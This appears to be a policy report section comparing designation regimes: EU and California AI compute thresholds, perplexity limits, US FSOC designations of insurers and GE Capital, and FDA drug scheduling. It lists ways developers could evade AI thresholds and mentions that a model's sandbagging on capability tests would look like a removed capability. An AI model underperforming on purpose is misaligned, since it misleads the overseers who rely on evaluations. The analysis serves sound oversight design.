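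Suppose the label would cost the developer €5 million, and training on 2 percent fewer tokens to avoid it would make the model worth €1 million less. The developer saves €4 million by making the cut. Such a small cut is worth making because the duties jump at the threshold. If they grew gradually with compute, it would save the developer very little. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the Act for sorting models into only two groups, with systemic risk or without, because this abandons the principle that duties should grow in proportion to risk.

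The error in a compute estimate can be larger than the cut a developer makes to stay under a threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that let a developer choose its own method of estimating compute, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25.

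### Ways round the threshold

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Stopping training at 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP is a clear example. The Act does not forbid this, but the European Commission can still designate the model based on its capabilities or users. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission said a model's autonomy or use of tools could be decisive.

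The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer also cannot stay below it by dividing training into stages and counting only one. If it uses 8 × 10^24 operations to teach a model to predict text and another 3 × 10^24 to improve its reasoning, each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it. The Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after starting the main training run belongs to the same model, so the developer cannot reset the count by renaming the improved version.

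The rule is less clear when a second company does the later training. The guidelines' rough test treats that company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Outsiders may struggle to apply either rule because they often don't know how two models are related. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published the required training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not owe a second summary if Luna is Sol's base model, but AIAL could not tell whether it is.

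Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, is harder to handle with a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A large model with 400 billion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8 × 10^23. The total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold. The large model might have needed 5 × 10^25 operations for its own training. Unless the small model's total includes some of that compute, the total will greatly understate the model's capabilities. Yew and colleagues note that developers have already made distilled models that perform nearly as well as larger ones on relevant tests. To designate such a model, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models by their capabilities.

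Yew and colleagues also describe decentralised training, which spreads the work over many devices, some of them outside the developer's control. A developer that trained a model this way could plausibly say it did not know the total compute used. Yew and colleagues recommend a technical standard for counting operations in these cases, and independent assessors to evaluate the risks.

### Keeping a model inside the company

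A company can also use a model internally without ever releasing it. This can be very valuable if the model writes the company's software or does its research, but it can be dangerous if somebody steals the model or it acts outside the company's control. Anthropic has at least three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's own index of general capability. Anthropic has given no sign that it is holding these models back to avoid EU law.

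The Act mostly applies to models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

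This appears to close the gap for the most capable models, at least when a company uses them in the EU. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises a legal memorandum that goes further, arguing that the Act can apply when a company uses a system abroad and its staff in the EU use the output. A developer could reply that its engineers in California are still doing research, or that it has put nothing on the EU market and is therefore not a provider. The guidelines cannot settle this because they are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

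### What developers have actually done

Most of these ways around the threshold are predictions. Yew and colleagues call them hypotheses and say that there was little documented avoision of the Act when they wrote in early 2025. They based these hypotheses partly on what companies have done under other laws. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.

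An official at the AI Office said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even the compulsory summaries of training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Companies can have many reasons for secrecy, including copyright lawsuits and competition, so their hesitation is only weak evidence that anyone is avoiding the label. Developers also had good reason to distil models before the Act existed, because small models are cheaper to run.

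Better evidence would be an unusual number of models just below 10^25 operations and a gap just above it. Researchers have found this pattern in banks' scores, which a later section covers. Finding it in AI would require reliable compute figures for many models, which developers often do not publish. The leading developers also have little reason to aim for 9.9 × 10^24 if their best models need several times that. The pattern is more likely among mid-sized developers, which could avoid the whole burden with a slightly smaller training run.

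### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other major changes. A model built with 7 × 10^25 operations and improved with another 4 × 10^25 is therefore above the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

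A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law adds duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it breaks these rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

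California deals with internal use more directly than the EU does. But no state official can designate a model below the threshold, however capable it is. The developer counts its own operations, and a model with a total of 9.9 × 10^25 is not a frontier model under SB 53. The state's technology department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. This approach is a sensible start when nobody knows which rules will work, but it produces no evidence about capable models below the threshold.

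### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

There may be many such models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many were far below that figure and that people tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute.

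SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. "Most" suggests that at least one model was above the threshold, and training one such model makes a company a frontier developer. Because Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, the law would still require it to have a safety framework. But the law does not require a release report for a model below the threshold, or require the framework to cover that model. Anthropic may do both anyway under its own policy.

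According to 机器之心, McCandlish was talking about single training runs, but California also counts the compute used for later changes to a model. Some Anthropic models could therefore exceed the state's threshold of 10^26 operations even if no single run did. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published each model's total.

In the EU, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is eight times over the threshold, so the presumption applies. It would not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^25. But a model that advances the frontier matches or exceeds the most advanced models almost by definition, so its developer should notify the Commission even if the model is below the threshold. The Commission would probably find it harder to prove that a developer had missed this duty than that it had miscounted its operations.

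Fixed compute thresholds also lose coverage as training becomes more efficient. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now would take 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. It would fall below California's threshold even if its developer made no effort to avoid it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover weak models from developers that use compute inefficiently.

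### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that takes efficiency into account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay dated 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

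The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman also called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

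The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures even though doing so significantly harmed its own interests. A compute threshold might miss a developer that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, but a perplexity limit would catch it.

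But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. If developers agreed to limit only loss, they could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. The EU and California do count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

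Kaplan also pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the results are not comparable. Private tests would also make a limit easy to game. A developer near a limit could test its model on code that is harder to predict and report a higher loss. It could also change how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 760 and the document has 1,000 tokens, for an average of 0.76. If the developer uses longer tokens and the document has 900, the same total gives an average of 0.84, and the model appears less capable although it has not changed.

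Measuring loss per character would keep a developer's choice of tokens from affecting the score. The choice of text could also affect it, so someone outside the companies would have to keep a document secret and test every developer's model on it. Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but neither of OpenAI's essays names an outsider who would check the scores.

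## Insurers and lenders against the "systemically important" label

In 2013, American financial regulators began designating companies as systemically important financial institutions, meaning that trouble at any of them could damage the wider economy. This looked easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, because a large company publishes its size in its accounts. The regulators designated three insurers and one lender. All four had lost the label by October 2018.

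| Company | Designated | Label removed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Regulators' vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Regulators' vote, after it shed about half its assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Regulators' vote, although it had grown |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

### How a company gets the label

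Some of the companies that spread the damage in the 2008 financial crisis were not banks, so bank regulators had not been supervising them as a whole. The best known was AIG, an insurer that the government rescued. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators led by the treasury secretary. The act let the council place a non-bank company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

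A company is eligible if at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets comes from finance. FSOC can then designate it if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its size, connections or mix of activities could do so even without distress. FSOC must consider ten factors, including the company's debts, its dealings with other large firms, its reliance on short-term borrowing and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

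The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company only if two-thirds of its voting members, including the treasury secretary, vote to do so, according to the council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). A president who dislikes designations can therefore stop them by appointing a secretary who agrees.

FSOC reviewed MetLife in three stages. Staff first screened many companies by numbers such as size and debt, then looked harder at a shorter list. A company learned it was under review only at the third stage, when it could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. MetLife got this notice in July 2013. It met officials 12 times and handed over more than 21,000 pages, according to *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the judgment that later overturned its designation. FSOC had designated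 it by nine votes to one. The dissenter was Roy Woodall, who held the council's seat for an insurance expert (Insurance Journal, 2014).

The Federal Reserve must then set rules for the company on capital, debt, cash reserves and risk management, and require a plan for winding it up if it fails. The Mercatus Center notes that designated companies also help pay for FSOC. *The Last SIFI*, a law review article, reports that Prudential put its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, though Prudential wanted to lose the label and had no reason to underestimate them. MetLife could not work out its costs when FSOC designated it, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for insurers.

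### How GE Capital shrank its way out

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had more than $549 billion in assets in 2013, according to Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric*. FSOC worried most about how GE Capital borrowed. The company had $43 billion outstanding in commercial paper, short-term debt that a company has to keep replacing, and no other company had issued more. Money market funds held much of it. If GE Capital had missed its payments, savers might have rushed to withdraw from those funds, and other companies might have been unable to borrow.

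In early 2015 GE Capital began meeting officials to discuss which changes would reduce the danger. It had about $482 billion in assets that March, according to the Federal Reserve's order setting new requirements for the company (Federal Register, 2015). The Federal Reserve postponed some of these requirements until January 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center described as a kind of "suspended designation" that gave the company time to carry out its plan.

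GE Capital got rid of roughly $272 billion in assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital*. It stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses, and a Goldman Sachs bank took over its last US deposits. On 31 March 2016, it asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to remove the "systemically important" label. FSOC (2016) agreed less than three months later, writing that the company had "fundamentally changed its business".

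The label was probably only one reason for the sales. Even if it had cost GE Capital $500 million a year, almost four times Prudential's figure, that would have been less than 0.2 percent of the assets the company gave up. Stricter capital rules may have mattered more than paperwork, and General Electric also wanted to focus on its industrial businesses again. Still, the company had told regulators that it intended to change enough to have the label removed, and its changes matched the risks that FSOC had identified in 2013. It could address those risks because FSOC had explained its reasons for the label. An AI developer that receives the US covered frontier model label has no right to a comparable explanation.

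FSOC has to review every designation at least once a year, and Morgan Lewis (2016) thought GE Capital's release might comfort other companies by showing that the label was reversible. Prudential asked for a hearing in 2013 and lost, but FSOC removed its designation five years later. The company had grown by then, and FSOC itself found no significant fall in its market exposure or investment portfolio, according to the Congressional Research Service. FSOC relied on Prudential's lower debt, its smaller exposures to the biggest banks and changes in state regulation. *The Last SIFI* calls the decision unwise and illegal.

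Braun (2021) notes that FSOC released Prudential after the Treasury, under President Trump, had said it would change how FSOC designated companies. By Prudential's own estimate, five years of waiting cost it about $675 million, at $135 million a year, and it kept its whole business. A company that expects the next administration to be friendlier has less reason to shrink as GE Capital did.

### Why MetLife won in court

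MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled its designation. She agreed that the company was eligible for the label but found that FSOC had reasoned badly about both the danger MetLife posed and the cost of designating it.

FSOC's 2012 guidance sorted the evidence into six categories. Three, including size and connections to other firms, measured how much damage a company's distress would do. The other three, including debt and reliance on short-term funding, measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. With MetLife, FSOC used all six to measure damage. It assumed the company was already in distress and asked what would follow, without estimating how likely that distress was.

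Collyer ruled that FSOC had changed its policy while insisting that it had not. An agency may change its policy, but it has to admit the change and give good reasons. She also found FSOC's estimate of the damage too vague. FSOC had added up what other firms "could" lose without subtracting $48.7 billion in collateral, the assets those firms could keep if MetLife failed to pay. It never projected their actual losses or showed how these would harm the economy.

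FSOC had objected that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise threshold". That is a reasonable worry, because large financial companies rarely fail and regulators have few cases from which to calculate the odds. Distress at MetLife was also conceivable. Money and Banking's *Too Big to Fail* reports that after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, insuring $10 million of MetLife's debt against default cost more than $500,000 a year. But if regulators ignore the likelihood of failure entirely, a company gains little by reducing it.

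FSOC argued that the law did not require it to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer disagreed, citing a Supreme Court decision from the year before, which held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore cost when it decided whether to regulate power plants. Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to consider any other "risk-related" factors it thinks appropriate, and she counted cost as one of them. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and FSOC had never answered that argument.

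This part of the ruling was hard for FSOC to comply with. The Federal Reserve writes the rules for a company after FSOC designates it, so FSOC has to weigh the cost of those rules before anyone knows it.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government promised to appeal, and it did. After the Trump administration took office, the two sides agreed in January 2018 to drop the case, so no higher court ever decided whether Collyer was right. Even though it had won, MetLife shrank while the appeal was pending by moving about $220 billion in assets to a new company.

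### Who has to prove the danger

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has since rewritten its guidance with almost every change of administration. In 2019 it promised to deal first with risky activities across the industry and to designate individual companies only in rare cases. It also promised to estimate the likelihood of distress and to designate a company only if the benefits justified the costs. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped all of these commitments.

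Officials presented possible revisions to FSOC in December 2025, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). In March 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose restoring the 2019 tests. Under the proposal, a company is a threat only if its trouble could do "severe damage" to the economy. Early in a review, FSOC would also suggest changes to the company, and it would generally expect the company or its regulators to address the danger within 180 days. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Some of those funds' managers had been possible candidates for designation.

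The result of a cost-benefit test depends heavily on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and supervising it costs $135 million a year. Supervision is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by more than 0.027 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,700. Nobody can measure such a small change for a company that has never failed. The company will therefore usually avoid the label if FSOC has to prove that the benefit is large enough, and usually be unable to remove it if the company has to prove that the benefit is smaller. An AI developer in the EU is in much the same position as that second company once its model passes the compute threshold.

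The 2026 proposal softens the test a little. FSOC would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely, and it would judge how likely the company's distress was by assuming a weak economy and stress across the whole industry. It could also use the known costs of the rules for large banks when a company does similar business.

### A decade without a designation

FSOC has not designated any company since MetLife in December 2014, although it could have met Collyer's main objection by openly changing its guidance. Another judge would not have had to follow her view on cost. Three months after the ruling, a commentator quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) expected no new designations in the foreseeable future.

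The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC selected no companies for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The committee responsible for designations never met in that time, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. FSOC said the committee had no company to discuss. The auditors noted that two other committees were watching for threats, and member agencies' answers to a questionnaire suggested that FSOC could do its job without the quarterly meetings. The auditors therefore proposed changing the charter to require a meeting only when a company is under in-depth review.

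Politics explains much of the gap, since the first Trump administration wanted fewer designations and the second has proposed making designation harder. The Biden administration made designation easier but still designated nobody, which is harder to explain by politics. It had only 14 months left in office when FSOC approved the 2023 guidance, and MetLife's review had taken 17 months from notice to designation. Fear of another lawsuit may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the late start.

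A large company can afford to fight the label. FSOC's budget for the 2027 fiscal year is $9.3 million, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). This understates its resources, because other agencies lend it staff. Even so, a 30 percent chance of avoiding five years of compliance costs would be worth about $200 million to a company in Prudential's position, so it could rationally spend far more on one lawsuit than FSOC's annual budget.

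### Is the label a promise of rescue?

If the government says a company's failure would threaten the economy, lenders may expect the government to rescue it and so charge it less interest, which would make the label an advantage. AIG's chairman welcomed designation as a government "seal of approval", according to Wallison (2014), a critic of the system. The Mercatus Center thought life insurers might benefit most, because their customers want a company that will still exist decades later.

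FSOC takes the opposite view. One of its legal purposes is to end the expectation of government rescues, and in its 2026 proposal it counts the loss of any "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit of designation.

Economists can test these claims against share prices with an event study. They predict a share's movement on a given day from the movement of the whole market, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual movement as the effect of the news. If a share that normally follows the market rises 5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its "abnormal return" is 4 percentage points. Naubert and Tesar applied this method to the day of Collyer's ruling in *The Value of Systemic Unimportance* (2019) and found significant positive abnormal returns for both MetLife and AIG.

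If investors had seen the label as a valuable promise of rescue, MetLife's shares should have fallen when it lost the label. AIG was not part of the case, so its investors probably thought it could shed the label too, even though its chairman had once welcomed the designation. The study covers one ruling and very few companies, and other news can move share prices on the same day.

Zanghieri (2015) studied a parallel list of insurers that an international board of regulators had drawn up. It included AIG, Prudential and MetLife, according to the American Action Forum. Shares in the companies on the list rose at first, with the largest gains at companies with more debt, as one would expect if investors hoped for rescues. The shares fell considerably when regulators explained how they would calculate the extra capital that these companies needed. Investors had guessed which companies would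 be on the list well before it was published, so price changes on the day of publication would miss part of the effect. Zanghieri worked for the insurer Generali, which had an interest in showing that the label was costly, but the result is more believable because an opponent of the label would not want to find the early rise. The net value of designation, v, seems to have been positive while the burdens were vague and negative once investors could estimate them.

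Cheaper borrowing is also worth less to an insurer than to a bank. An insurer with $20 billion in debt would need the label to lower its interest rate by almost 0.7 percentage points to cover $135 million in yearly compliance costs. A bank that borrows $300 billion from investors would need a reduction of less than 0.05 points to cover the same costs. Insurers get most of their money from customers' premiums, so they save little when lenders expect a rescue.

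The law also treated banks differently. It automatically applied the stricter rules to every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets, so large banks had few unlabelled rivals of their own size. The Federal Reserve also already supervised these banks. The insurers, by contrast, complained that they had to compete with companies that escaped the new rules.

An insurer may benefit from the expectation of a rescue even without the label. GlobalCapital's *Despite losing Sifi designation, AIG is still too big to fail* argued that AIG remained too large for any government to let it collapse. If lenders believe this, AIG escaped the burden of the label without losing the benefit. Leading AI companies may be in a similar position, since customers can learn that a model is powerful without an official label.

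### The companies that gain from designation

Clearing houses have more to gain from designation. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract, collects cash from both to protect itself, and pays one side if the other defaults. If it failed, every trader who relied on it could be in trouble at once. A separate part of Dodd-Frank lets FSOC designate clearing houses and payment systems as systemically important financial market utilities, and it designated eight in July 2012.

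These companies have to meet stricter risk standards and tell regulators in advance about important changes to their rules. In return, the label makes them eligible for an account at the Federal Reserve, which may also pay them interest and lend to them in an emergency. An account is valuable to a clearing house because it would otherwise have to leave much of its cash with commercial banks, which could fail in the same crisis.

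The insurers received no comparable service with their label. An AI developer would have less reason to avoid designation if it came with something useful that only a government could supply. But to get that benefit, developers might exaggerate how dangerous their models are. A clearing house would find it hard to exaggerate its importance, because regulators can see how much business passes through it.

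### What accounts show and tests do not

The insurers and GE Capital disputed what their size meant, but they could not plausibly hide it, because auditors, investors and several regulators checked their accounts. With $60 million at stake and a 99 percent chance of detection, a fine of about $600,000 is enough to make hiding unprofitable. The same calculation for an AI developer, with a 20 percent chance of detection, required a fine of $240 million. Financial companies therefore spent money on lawyers, lobbying and restructuring, while an AI developer can often avoid designation for less money by testing its model less thoroughly.

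GE Capital could also prove that it had become safer, because outsiders could see that other companies now owned its businesses. Balance sheets are imperfect evidence, since some global banks reduce their figures around the date regulators measure them. But an AI developer that claims to have removed a dangerous capability can usually offer only a lower test score, which sandbagging would also produce. Someone other than the developer would have to test the model rigorously before the developer could shed the designation.

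The same difference affects the burden of proof. It was reasonable to expect FSOC to prove its case against MetLife because it had the company's accounts and 21,000 pages of evidence. If an AI authority has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can leave it with little evidence by running few tests. Making the developer prove that its model is safe would remove the advantage of running few tests, but it would also label harmless models dangerous if their developers cannot afford the tests. A compromise would be to presume that a model is dangerous only when its developer refuses to let outsiders test it properly.

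## Drug makers and the controlled-substance schedules

American law makes it hard for a drug maker to keep a drug off the controlled-substance schedules by running few tests. A company that wants to sell a new medicine that acts on the brain has to study whether people are likely to abuse it, give the government the raw data and propose how strictly to control the drug. But the company still designs and runs the studies.

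### The five schedules and who decides

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and contains drugs, such as heroin, that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Drugs in the other four schedules have medical uses, and the controls loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, ketamine in III, diazepam (Valium) in IV and some codeine cough medicines in V.

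The law lists eight factors for officials to consider, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out in its guidance to companies, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017). They are the drug's potential for abuse, its effects on the body, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the history and current pattern of abuse, the extent and significance of that abuse, the risk to public health, the drug's tendency to cause dependence, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already controlled.

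Under the U.S. Code (2024), the attorney general can begin the process on their own initiative, at the health department's request or "on the petition of any interested party". The attorney general usually leaves the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before controlling a drug or removing its controls, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. The FDA leads these evaluations, with the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026).

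Early drafts of the act let the attorney general decide alone. As Marks notes, the version that Congress passed binds the attorney general to the health department's scientific and medical recommendations. If the department recommends no control, the DEA can't impose it. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. That count excludes pending cases, which the DEA can hold up for years. Still, a drug maker that wants a lenient schedule mainly has to persuade the FDA, which is part of the health department.

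### What a schedule costs the seller

The DEA sets yearly production quotas for drugs in Schedules I and II, so a manufacturer can't simply make more when demand rises. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) reported that shortages of medicines containing controlled substances had increased over the previous decade, and recommended better management of the quotas. Wosinska's *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* proposes moving the quotas from the DEA to the FDA.

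Patients need a new prescription each time they run out of a Schedule II drug. For Schedules III and IV, a doctor can allow up to five refills within six months. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must register with the DEA, keep detailed records and protect their stock from theft. Some doctors avoid prescribing controlled drugs when there is an alternative.

Scheduling can also delay a launch. The FDA approved the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in June 2012, but its makers couldn't sell it until the DEA put it in Schedule IV, which took almost another year. RPM Report's *DEA Delays in Scheduling Are Offsetting FDA’s Improved Decision Making* called such waits a "regulatory purgatory". Congress responded in 2015 with a law that generally gives the DEA 90 days to schedule a drug. The law also postpones the official approval date until the DEA has acted, so the wait no longer uses up a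 company's period of market exclusivity.

Lost sales are probably the largest cost of scheduling for most successful drugs. Suppose a medicine would earn $500 million a year without controls, and placing it in Schedule IV would reduce prescriptions by 10 percent. The company would lose $500 million in sales over ten years. The net value of designation, v, is therefore strongly negative, and a small change in study design could be worth a great deal.

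Having several schedules slightly reduces a maker's temptation to lower its drug's result, because a small change may move the drug only from Schedule IV to Schedule V. By contrast, an EU developer that trains its model just below the compute threshold avoids the presumption altogether.

### How a maker tests its own drug

The FDA recommends that a company first find out whether its drug reaches the brain and acts there. If it does, the company tests it on animals, usually rats. In a drug discrimination study, rats learn to press one lever after a dose of a known drug of abuse and another after a placebo. The researchers then give them the new drug and see which lever they press. In a self-administration study, the rats can press a lever to get a dose, and the researchers see whether they keep pressing it.

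If the animals or early patients show signs that the drug is attractive, the company will probably have to run a human abuse potential study. The volunteers take similar drugs for pleasure but are not dependent on them. They rate how much they like a drug from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. To qualify, a volunteer has to rate a placebo between 40 and 60 and a known drug of abuse outside that range, with at least 15 points between the two scores. This excludes people who can't tell a drug from a placebo.

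Each remaining volunteer then takes every treatment in a random order without knowing which is which. The treatments are a placebo, one or two doses of the known drug and at least three doses of the new one. The highest dose of the new drug should normally be two or three times the highest dose the company proposes for patients, if that is safe.

The FDA's statistical test presumes that the new drug is as attractive as the known one. The company has to disprove this. Write μ_C for the average liking score of the known drug, μ_T for that of the new drug and δ for a margin that the company fixes in advance. To show that its drug is less attractive, the company needs enough evidence to conclude that:

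**μ_C − μ_T > δ**

Suppose volunteers like the new drug 20 points less on average than the comparison drug, individual differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the required gap, δ, is 10 points. With 36 volunteers, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true gap exceeds about 11.6 points, so the drug passes. With nine volunteers and the same average, that lower bound drops to about 1.4 points, and the drug fails.

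A careless or undersized study therefore hurts the drug maker, whereas in AI testing it usually helps a developer that wants a low score. The FDA also requires the known drug of abuse to produce a clearly stronger response than the placebo, because a study that can't detect a known drug of abuse can't show that a new drug lacks abuse potential. AI testers could similarly check that their methods bring out a dangerous ability in a model already known to have it.

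### Where the maker can influence the result

The company chooses the highest dose it will propose for patients, and the study's doses depend on that choice. If it proposes 50 milligrams, it will normally test up to 150, and if it proposes 100, up to 300. Some people who buy the drug illegally will take much more than either. The company can't choose the dose freely, because proposing a low one means giving up some medical uses, but it knows when a lower dose would help.

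A strong comparison drug makes a new drug look mild. If volunteers rate their liking for the new drug at 70, it is 5 points behind a comparison drug that scores 75, but 20 behind one that scores 90. The FDA prefers the comparison to be an approved, controlled drug that works in a similar way, given at a dose known to produce liking. A company whose drug works in an entirely new way has to suggest a comparison and justify it. A stronger comparison drug doesn't change the 20-point gap between the new drug and a placebo that scores 50, so the choice is more likely to affect which schedule a drug gets than whether it gets one.

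The comparison drug also affects who takes part, because volunteers should have experience with drugs of the same class. People who enjoy stimulants may dislike something that feels like a sedative. The main analysis covers only volunteers who complete the study, so a company may lose some ratings if it tests a dose strong enough to make people sleepy or sick.

Companies also record side effects in ordinary clinical trials. The FDA regards euphoria as a key sign of abuse potential, but it generally does not infer abuse potential when an antidepressant produces "elevated mood" without clear euphoria. A doctor recording a patient's description may have to choose between the two terms, so the FDA wants to read the detailed case notes as well as the totals.

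Industry has also tried to narrow the testing requirements. In comments on a draft of the guidance, the biotechnology trade association BIO (2010) objected that the FDA would require an assessment of any drug that affects the brain, including antidepressants with no known potential for abuse. BIO wanted no further tests when animal studies and clinical trials gave no warning signs. The FDA partly agreed. Under its final guidance, a drug without such signs will probably not need the human study, but the company should ask the agency to confirm this.

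The FDA receives the full study plans and primary data, and its controlled-substance specialists write their own analysis of the eight factors. They can also advise the company before it runs a study. If the ingredient is already sold, legally or illegally, they can look at reports from poison centres, hospitals and the police. But the FDA does not normally repeat the human study, so it is better able to catch an omitted result or a faulty calculation than a design weakness that nobody noticed at the time.

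### Makers' petitions to remove controls

Several companies have petitioned to have their own drugs removed from the schedules. Three of the drugs were in Schedule II because they were chemical derivatives of opium. The schedule covers all such derivatives except those it names as exceptions, so a new one can start there even if it has the opposite effect to an opioid.

| Drug | Company | Schedule | Control ended | Main reason |
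|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxegol | AstraZeneca | II | January 2015 | It blocks opioid receptors |
| Naldemedine | Shionogi | II | September 2017 | It blocks opioid receptors |
| Epidiolex | GW Pharmaceuticals | V | 2020 | Congress changed the law on hemp |
| Samidorphan | Alkermes | II | April 2021 | It blocks opioid receptors |
| Fenfluramine | Zogenix | IV | December 2022 | Little evidence of abuse |

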